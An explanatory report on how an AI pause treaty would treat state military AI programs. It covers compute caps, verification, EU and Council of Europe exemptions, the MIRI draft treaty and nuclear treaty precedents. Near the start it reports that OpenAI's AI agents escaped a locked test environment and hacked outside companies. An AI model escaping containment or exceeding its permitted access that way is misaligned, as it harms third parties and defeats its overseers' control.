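# Would an International AI Pause Exempt or Conceal State Military Programs?

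## What an AI pause would restrict and which state programs it would reach

An AI *pause* is an agreed halt or limit on developing more capable artificial intelligence. A *slowdown* is milder and lets development continue at a restricted pace. A single government could impose either on its own companies, but rival countries would carry on, so the discussion usually turns to an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. Those governments also have armed forces and intelligence services that use AI and want better systems. A *state program* is AI development that such services run or commission, for example a battle-planning tool that the Pentagon pays a company to build. An *enforcer state* is a government that helps write and enforce a ban and could itself break it. The United States and China would both be enforcer states under any meaningful pause, and each would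 have to decide what to do about its own programs.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate change of speed, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. In September Anthropic's chief executive did call for slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed limits first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments, to the extent that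 compliance can be checked. By November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was outlining a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself, though he still called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable". China's foreign ministry dismissed the September call as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behavior in their own models.

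### What a pause would limit

AI models get their abilities through training, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. The strongest models at any given time are called *frontier models*. A pause could cap the size of training runs or the number of advanced chips that anyone may gather in one place without monitoring. It could also ban some kinds of research, such as work on more efficient training methods or experiments in which AI systems design their successors. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, combines all of these restrictions.

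Most proposals measure computing power because outsiders have some hope of counting it. A hundred thousand AI chips fill large buildings, draw as much electricity as a small city and come from a handful of manufacturers. A better training method is harder to detect because it can be an idea that only one researcher knows.

The unit for a training run is the *FLOP*, a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. Developers measure a run by the total number of FLOP in it. For a stock of chips the unit is the *H100-equivalent*, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, so that 10,000 chips half as fast as an H100 count as 5,000. An H100 manages about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and real training gets perhaps 40% of that. The two units then connect through a simple product:

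total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 29 days on 100,000, and almost eight years on 1,000. A cap on run size is a promise about behavior, so it tends to come with a cap on chips, which limits how quickly a government could break that promise.

Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and perhaps a worsening one, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that the latest gains come mostly from training existing models for longer on older clusters of chips. A cap that covers only the large initial training run would miss much of this later training.

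People who want a slowdown also haven't settled what to measure. Leicht lists the candidates as models' abilities, the allocation of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. IFP, a Washington think tank, would set thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research. When a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety work, or into running existing models and building applications for them. Those applications could be military, so unless a rule prohibited it, a state program could come out of such a slowdown with more computing power than it had before.

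### Terms for checking and cheating

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Verification* is how each country checks that the other keeps the agreement. Some of this needs nobody's permission. A country can use its own intelligence tools, called *national technical means*, to photograph a new data center by satellite or intercept a message about a chip order. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to develop this kind of unilateral monitoring for AI chips.

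Other means need the host's consent. If China reports a data center and opens it to monitoring, that site is a *declared facility*. If the United States suspects a second, unreported site and asks for inspectors to go there at a few days' notice, that request is for a *challenge inspection*. China may reply that the building also holds military secrets. The usual compromise is *managed access*, inspection rules that let the host shield its secrets while showing that it complies. China might cover the screens and keep inspectors to one corridor, but let them count the chips and read the electricity meters.

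A government could exceed the cap in several ways. It could negotiate an *exemption*, a written rule that places an activity outside the ban or outside its inspections, such as a clause that lifts the cap for national defense. It could run a *secret program*, which is banned activity that it hides from the other parties. An example is a 10^27 FLOP training run in a bunker that the budget lists as a weather center. Or it could attempt a *breakout*, a rush to the forbidden capability before the other parties can respond. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents in declared facilities could expel the inspectors and train a 10^26 FLOP model within a month.

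### Training, adapting and using

"Military AI" may refer to any of three activities, and a pause would apply to them very differently.

Training a frontier model from scratch takes the most chips and money, and only a few companies do it. There is no public evidence that any country's armed forces have done it on their own. A cap on large training runs would directly restrict this kind of training.

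Adapting a model means changing a finished model for a new purpose, usually with a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. Contract papers show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). According to the news site The Decoder, a more ambitious plan would let companies train copies of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, inside accredited data centers. Until then, the models could read such data but not be trained on it.

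Using a model means running it without changing it. US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Intelligence analysts also use a model when they have it summarize intercepted messages, and officers use one when they have it propose targets.

A pause on training may still let states adapt and use the models they already have. A government that has a copy of the strongest model when the pause begins would keep it, and could spend the following years fitting it to weapons and intelligence work. There is also no sharp line between training and adapting, since adapting a model is training on a smaller scale. If Hammond is right about where recent gains come from, a state could improve a model considerably through many modest runs, each under the cap. To prevent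 this, inspectors would have to add up all the computing power that goes into a model over its life, and it is not obvious how they could do that for a model on a classified network.

### American programs in late 2026

The United States has published a good deal about its plans for military AI. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force in a memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is nearly the opposite of the case for a slowdown. Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its makers intend.

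Hegseth named seven lead projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network applies AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million staff. As Hegseth described them, all seven projects concern adapting and using AI, and none consists of training a frontier model. But he also ordered the department to speed up "special initiatives" in classified annexes, including one annex that he sent separately with the memo. Outsiders cannot tell whether those initiatives include any model training.

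The department depends on private companies for its models. Hegseth told his AI office to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also ordered that contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had already signed contracts in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of these contract documents, which his outlet, The Intercept, obtained through a lawsuit.

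The military's dependence on Anthropic became clear when the relationship broke down. In February 2026 Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those terms and designated the company a supply chain risk. By May it had cleared AI from eight other companies for networks that carry data classified as secret or above (Breaking Defense, 2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the move away from Anthropic was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake because the lead among companies changes every month.

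A pause on company training would also indirectly restrict the Pentagon by stopping its supply of better models. That would give the Pentagon a strong reason to ask for an exemption or commission its own training runs. For now, access to frontier models does not mean full use of them. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July, but the number of users is weak evidence of what they can do with it.

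A cap on training runs would hardly affect the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would almost entirely use AI rather than train it. Hegseth announced the command on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, and would bring scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo that sets a target of October 1, 2027 for initial operations, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not grant it.

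The public record lacks some of the information a treaty negotiator would most want, including the contents of the classified annex. Many of the contract pages are heavily redacted, and as of September the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, not its competitors'. Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing power but gave no figure. He also meant to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing. That complicates any count of the chips a state program uses, because they may be in a company's building and serve ordinary customers for most of the day.

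### What is known of China

Outsiders know much less about China's programs. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", so the ambition is official. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military intelligence. They built it by adapting Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. A research paper is weak evidence of what an army has in service, but this one shows that a military can adapt a foreign model without training a frontier model or asking the foreign model's developer. A later pause would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

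No reliable public figures show how many advanced chips the Chinese military controls or how much work Chinese AI companies do for it. It is unclear whether the military has trained a large model of its own. Americans publish more about their programs, but that does not mean that they have more to hide or that their programs are larger.

### Four ways a pause could treat these programs

Under *equal limits*, state programs would face the same caps and inspections as everyone else. In the United States, a company working for the Pentagon could train in a classified data center only what it could train in an ordinary one, and outside inspectors could verify this. Equal limits on training would still favor whichever government had the best model at the start.

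A written exemption would place some defense or intelligence work outside the agreement's caps or inspections. Everyone would know the exemption existed, though perhaps not what work was being done under it. A secret program would violate the agreement, and the outcome would depend on how large the program could grow before others found it.

In a *state monopoly*, only one or a few governments may build or use the most capable AI. A secret program could lead to one, and so could an exemption, especially where a government also has power over what private developers may release. If companies stopped training larger models while a defense clause let the Pentagon keep commissioning them, the strongest models would exist only on classified networks, even if every party complied fully. Hegseth's 30-day deadline would never start for those models, because it runs from a model's public release and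 they would not be released publicly.

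## What AI laws and pause proposals say about military programs

No government has signed an AI pause, so the nearest evidence of how one would treat state programs comes from the AI rules governments have accepted and the pauses drafted by researchers, campaigners and company heads. Governments exempted their armed forces from the binding rules. Most people who draft pauses either want to cover state programs or don't mention them, and one group has written treaty language that sets out what covering them would involve.

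### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets common rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU, with stricter duties for those classed as high-risk. The Act isn't a pause, because it doesn't cap training runs, but the EU would probably amend it if the EU joined a pause.

Under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply where someone sells, deploys or uses a system "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who owns it. If a private company builds an image-recognition tool only for the French army, the Act doesn't apply. If the company also sells the tool to airports for screening baggage, the Act covers those sales. Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, whatever kind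 of organization they entrust with the work.

Lawmakers explained the EU AI Act's military exemption in one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, *Recital 24* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Their reasons were mostly about who has the power to regulate. They cited the EU treaty article that leaves national security to the member states. They added that defence policy is subject to public international law, which they treated as the better place for rules on military AI.

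Some lawyers think the exemption is vulnerable to legal challenge. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, says negotiators settled the exemption in the last stage of their talks. It argues that the exemption contradicts earlier rulings by EU courts and that a future ruling could narrow it. Governments may also struggle to separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which includes ordinary policing and is not exempt. These arguments could bring some surveillance systems back under the Act, but they would do much less to bring in an army's own models.

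In July 2026, EU lawmakers could easily have revised the military exemption in Article 2 of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 of that article and added a paragraph 13, but left the exemption in paragraph 3 unchanged. This is only modest evidence that the exemption is secure, because the package was meant to simplify compliance for businesses and military AI was not its focus. If the EU implemented a pause by adding a training cap to the Act, the exemption would probably cover models trained solely for a defence ministry, unless lawmakers chose otherwise.

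### The Council of Europe convention

European lawmakers pointed to international law, but the next treaty on AI did not take up the task. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024, five weeks after the AI Act took effect. Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private companies that act for them, which would ordinarily include a ministry and its contractors, but the rest of the article exempts most state programs.

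Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law, human rights obligations and its own democratic institutions. A government may therefore exempt its intelligence services. National defence is excluded automatically and without conditions, because such matters "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The article also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

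That last exclusion would matter most for a pause, because a pause restricts what developers do before anyone uses a model. The convention mostly does not cover this stage, for civilian companies as well as armies, so it would be a poor base for a cap on training even without the defence clause.

Opinio Juris' legal commentary *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national security clause as a "blanket exemption" that applies regardless of the type of organization doing the work. "Blanket" may be a little strong, since critics can cite the human rights condition against a government. But the convention does not require a government that relies on the clause to show anyone what it is doing.

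The defence clause is weaker evidence of what governments want than the national security clause. The European Commission (2025) traced the defence clause to the Council of Europe's Statute, the founding document that keeps the organization out of defence matters. The negotiators therefore had little room to include defence, just as EU lawmakers had little power over their members' national security. A new agreement between the United States and China would start without either constraint. On national security, the Council of Europe negotiators could have demanded more but chose to let each government decide.

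### The Paris Call and the Trump-Xi talks

Governments have also made political statements about advanced AI that stop short of a treaty. On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, the United Kingdom and Japan, along with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports six countries and ten companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most for a pause, signed.

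The declaration does not mention military or defence programs, and it treats governments and developers as separate groups. Under it, "policy makers" clarify who is legally responsible for harm and protect whistleblowers, while "developers of frontier models" disclose what their models can do and build in ways to shut them down, "including during training and internal use". A defence ministry that trained its own model would belong to both groups, a case the declaration does not address. The ministry is arguably among the "actors in the AI ecosystem" whom the signatories hold accountable, but the signatories promised to publish only the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, and a defence ministry would regard most of its findings as sensitive. France and the United Kingdom could sign without changing their military programs.

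The United States and China have held direct talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

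Bessent was more specific about the military, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this. The promise concerns the use of AI, so even if both governments keep it, an army could train a model of any size and comply by having an officer approve each strike.

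### Yudkowsky's demand for no exceptions

The clearest demand to include armed forces came from outside government. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, proposed a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved.

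Yudkowsky proposed that governments track sales of AI chips and be willing to use airstrikes to destroy any large cluster that a country outside the agreement built. He did not explain how members would inspect one another's armed forces, which would also carry out the airstrikes. A magazine article does not need to include an inspection protocol, but without one, a rule of no exceptions relies on the good faith of the states with the most reason to break it.

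### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 four researchers at Yudkowsky's institute published a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

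The draft binds governments directly. Under Article IV(1), each party agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds", and also not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The first commitment covers a defence ministry's own computers, and the draft contains no exemption for armed forces or intelligence services. A ministry could not argue that it wanted a bigger model only for planning supply routes, because the definitions in Article II require the parties to assume that any unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence.

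The limits depend on the number of operations in a training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may do further training on a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^22 FLOP but below those ceilings, a run needs advance approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much computing as the top limit allows. The proposal estimates that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. It sets the top limit below the level at which its authors expect models to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

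The limit on further training may matter more to armed forces than the limit on new models, because it restricts how far a government could adapt a model it already had. But each run counts separately under the draft, so a government could still carry out a long series of smaller runs, and those below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

The approval process would be very hard for a defence ministry to accept. Suppose the Pentagon wanted to use a training run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP to adapt a model to surveillance reports. It would have to submit its training code and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the training data. Because some of that data may be classified, the draft includes rules on logging and copying to prevent leaks. The Pentagon would then need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the Chinese inspector could refuse.

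The same would apply in reverse to the People's Liberation Army. Neither military seems likely to agree to this for work it cares about. Each would more likely keep its training runs below 10^22 FLOP, look for an exception, or hide the runs.

Each party would also have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and hand over a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers. The agreement has no separate rule for military clusters. Its enforcement article goes further than Yudkowsky did in 2023, because it allows a state to sabotage or destroy AI hardware as a last resort even when the violator is a party to the agreement.

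Much military AI would still continue, because parties could keep running existing models on monitored chips. Research on specific applications would also remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. The proposal's examples are civilian, such as drug discovery and climate modeling, but a drone navigation system might also qualify.

### Carve-outs under Article IV(4)

A state program could get easier treatment under Article IV(4) of the draft treaty. The article lets the treaty's technical body authorize carve-outs for medical uses, driverless cars, tests of a model's safety and any other work that its Director-General judges to be safe. A carve-out could permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for smaller runs.

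Military work is not on the list, and nothing in the paragraph rules it out. Whether it would be allowed depends largely on what "safe" means. The paper's main concern is that an AI could escape human control. By that standard, a model that only steers missiles might be quite safe, though the neighbors of the country that owned the missiles would not consider it safe.

The United States and China can each veto an exemption. But if both wanted bigger models for missile defence, they could agree not to veto each other's requests, and smaller countries would have no vote.

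Another version of the article, *Article IV*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council for a carve-out. The two versions differ more on secrecy than on carve-outs. In the website version, the inspection agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and an application counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes information about declared runs to the US and Chinese governments. A defence ministry would find the website version easier to accept, but its rivals would have to trust the agency's word.

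### Lighter access under Article VII(5)

The other opening is in Article VII(5), where Scher and colleagues let the technical body use different inspection methods at different data centers, depending on how likely a site is to be doing AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, stricter security rules and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors".

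The authors give a practical and a political reason for monitoring some data centers more closely than others. A data center that previously trained frontier models could contribute more to a violation, so it may need closer monitoring. The authors also expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", some of which have a lot of computing power but do nothing with AI. Lighter access would make the treaty easier for those governments to accept.

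They also worry that different treatment could damage the agreement if parties came to see it as unfair. Their commentary doesn't say which parties, but a heavily inspected company might resent the privacy of a nearby military site. Countries with few classified data centers might also object, since they would gain little from the rule while countries that did much of their computing at such sites would gain a lot.

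Governments would also have a reason to call more of their data centers sensitive. This could be a serious problem in the United States, where military and commercial work may share a building. The draft has the technical body coordinate the different approaches, so a government could not choose its own category unilaterally, though it could argue for one.

A sensitive site with lighter access would still face the same limits on training, so it would not strictly be exempt. The authors insist that someone must still verify that the site is not doing dangerous AI work. Under Article VII(3), if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a site, the chips there must be switched off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. On paper, a military that refused to be checked would lose the use of its chips.

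In practice the default may be less firm, because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. The site could also be small, since about 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 29 days. It is unclear whether automated monitoring could reliably detect such a run inside a classified building, and the draft leaves most of the methods to be worked out later.

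### Proposals that do not single out armed forces

The campaign group PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty that bans training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee of safety (PauseAI, 2024). A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The FLOP limit is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs, and governments would check for illegal ones by inspecting data centers, monitoring energy use, tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers.

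PauseAI's proposal does not mention military programs. Its limit applies to models in general, so it is most naturally read as covering government models too. The group also argues that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for armies. But governments are used to excluding defence, as the two European texts show, and if a treaty did not mention military programs, each government could claim that it never meant to include its own forces.

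PauseAI's proposal would in one respect be stricter on armed forces than the MIRI draft. The agency would approve the deployment of models as well as their training, and it would allow deployment only if a model had no dangerous capabilities. Military cyber tools are built to have such capabilities, so if the agency applied the rule literally, it would have to refuse many systems that the MIRI draft would let armies keep running. Governments might demand an exemption in response.

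The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published an international plan and a set of domestic ones. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the employees' open letter of July 2026, describes the international plan, "AI 2040: Plan A", as an ambitious effort to control when AIs above a given level of capability are built. Under Plan A, governments would coordinate internationally before they introduced serious rules at home. This short description does not specify how the plan would treat military programs.

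The group's domestic proposals are more specific and apply to companies. For a temporary pause, the government could require companies to use all their computing power for *inference*, or running finished models, for outside customers rather than for training new models. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70% for such customers and 25% for safety research that the company must mostly publish. Another option would let companies use AI for their own AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance.

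As with IFP's plan, these rules could give state programs more computing power. The Pentagon is an outside customer, so a company that had to stop training could serve military users instead and still comply. A government laboratory with its own chips would not face the limits unless lawmakers extended them beyond companies. AI Futures Project does consider that a government might misuse its power, but only its power as a regulator. It warns that "government malice" could corrupt the more subjective risk assessments, and for that reason it prefers simple limits on computing power, which would affect all the leading companies equally.

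Amodei's November 2026 outline also places the duties on labs and makes the government the regulator. The legislation he proposed would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A law of this kind would cover much of the military AI in the United States, because private labs train the models that the Pentagon uses. It could cover a model that a lab built under a classified contract if Congress did not exempt such contracts and the evaluators had security clearances. For models that the government trained itself, Congress would need to explicitly give the agency that can stop a company's training run the power to stop one by another part of the government.

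### The texts compared

| Text | What it limits | State programs | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Sale and use of AI systems in the EU | Exempt if the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | Conformity assessments and national authorities, for systems in scope |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Defence excluded; each party may leave out national security | Follow-up mechanism set up by the convention |
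| Paris Call (2026) | Conduct of frontier developers, by political promise | Not mentioned | Independent evaluation "where appropriate"; incident reports |
| Trump-Xi talks (2026) | Military decisions made with AI, by spoken understanding | Covered for use only | None announced |
| Yudkowsky in TIME (2023) | All large training runs | Covered, with no exceptions | Chip tracking and intelligence |
| PauseAI (2024) | Training beyond GPT-4 or 10^25 FLOP; deployment of dangerous models | Not mentioned; general wording would include them | Inspections, energy monitoring, chip tracking, whistleblowers |
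| MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Training above 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring above 10^22 | Covered; carve-outs and lighter physical access possible | Declared facilities, on-site inspectors, national intelligence |
| Domestic plans by AI Futures Project (2026) | How US companies use their computing power and models | Rules apply to companies | Auditors inside companies |
| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Risky training and fast self-improvement at frontier labs | Duties fall on labs | Outside testing and evaluators inside labs |

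## Written exemptions in nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

The military exemptions in AI laws are too new to have much of a record, but nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have records of up to 56 years. The governments that wrote those treaties kept some freedom of action for themselves. They created a legal class with lighter duties, let navies remove nuclear fuel from inspection, and permitted research close to what the treaties prohibit. The United States also passed a law that gives inspectors fewer powers than the treaty it had joined.

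### Two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of all its peaceful nuclear work. The five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no date by which they must give up their own weapons.

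The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which it calls *safeguards*. Its staff check records, measure uranium and plutonium, and install seals and cameras to make sure no material has gone missing. The five nuclear-weapon states may decline safeguards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, points out that the United States has no obligation to accept them.

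The United States volunteered for inspections anyway, mostly for commercial reasons. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their trade secrets, while their American competitors went uninspected. On December 2, President Johnson responded by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, calls the two offers instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries.

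Johnson's exclusion became Article 1 of a safeguards agreement that took effect in December 1980. The United States alone decides which facilities to list, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. The United States can remove a facility that takes on national security work, and it can move nuclear material from a listed site to an unlisted one. The first list had more than 200 facilities. In 1981 the IAEA picked two commercial reactors and a fuel factory for full inspections. Cost was one reason it chose so few. The United States and Britain had offered about as many facilities as there were in all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, so inspecting all of them would have doubled the safeguards budget.

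These inspections were meant to show other countries that American companies bore the same burden as their own. They could not reveal a forbidden American weapons program, because the treaty does not forbid one.

In the 1990s, after Iraq had hidden a weapons program from IAEA inspectors, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The United States signed a version in 1998 that kept its national security exclusion, in Article 1.b. Congress explained in the U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol that the United States "will not allow any inspection activities" at places of direct national security significance and will not declare any information about them.

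The NPT would almost certainly have failed without its exemption for the existing nuclear powers. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union showed any sign of accepting a treaty that opened its weapons laboratories to inspectors. With the exemption, nearly every country has joined. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons. India objected from the start that the treaty discriminated between countries.

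The record on Article VI is poor for the first two decades and mixed after that. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature, about 70,000 by the mid-1980s, and about 12,000 by 2025. Most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow around and after the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to tell how much Article VI contributed. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2019. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the five must bring disarmament talks to a conclusion as well as hold them. But Article VI has no deadline, inspector or penalty, so a government can negotiate slowly for decades and still claim to comply.

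An AI treaty could copy the NPT by recognizing states that had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before some date as "frontier states". These states would keep their programs, and all others would accept a cap and inspectors. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that a non-proliferation treaty with norms on use is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology. The paper found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when they had no ready substitute for it.

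If that is right, the most achievable AI agreement may exempt the countries that matter most. The NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries while the existing arsenals grew. A similar AI treaty might help if the main danger is that many governments or terrorists get hold of strong models. It would help much less if the danger is that a leading developer loses control of its own model, because the leading developers would be exempt.

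The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a more modest privilege. They alone make up the initial Executive Council that governs the agreement. This puts them in a separate class for voting but does not allow them more computing power.

### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The non-nuclear-weapon states also got a military exemption. The NPT forbids them nuclear explosives but not reactors that power submarines. In 1970 and 1971, a committee of nearly 50 governments drafted INFCIRC/153, the model for these states' safeguards agreements. The committee had to decide how inspectors should treat uranium that a state wanted for its navy.

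The committee responded with paragraph 14. VCDNP (2023), a research center in Vienna, explains that a state must make an arrangement with the IAEA before using nuclear material in a military activity the NPT allows, and that safeguards then stop applying to that material. The committee had submarines specifically in mind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017).

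To fuel a submarine with uranium, Brazil would have to tell the IAEA its plans and give an assurance that the uranium would not go into weapons. The two sides would agree, as far as possible, on how long the uranium would stay outside safeguards, and Brazil would keep the agency informed of its amount and composition. Safeguards would apply again as soon as the uranium returned to peaceful use, as InDepthNews notes. The IAEA could not ask for classified knowledge of the military activity, and its agreement would not amount to approval of that activity. The agency would know how much uranium the Brazilian navy held but could not check what the navy did with it.

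Nobody has settled how far the exemption reaches. A paper circulated by the IAEA says the agency's staff know of no formal definition of a "non-proscribed military activity". On a narrow reading, the exemption starts when the fuel goes into the submarine. On a broad reading, it could start at the factory that makes the fuel, or even at the enrichment plant, which would exempt whole buildings from inspection. Philippe (2014) argues that the clause limits the agency's power to verify that nobody diverts material to weapons, which is its main job.

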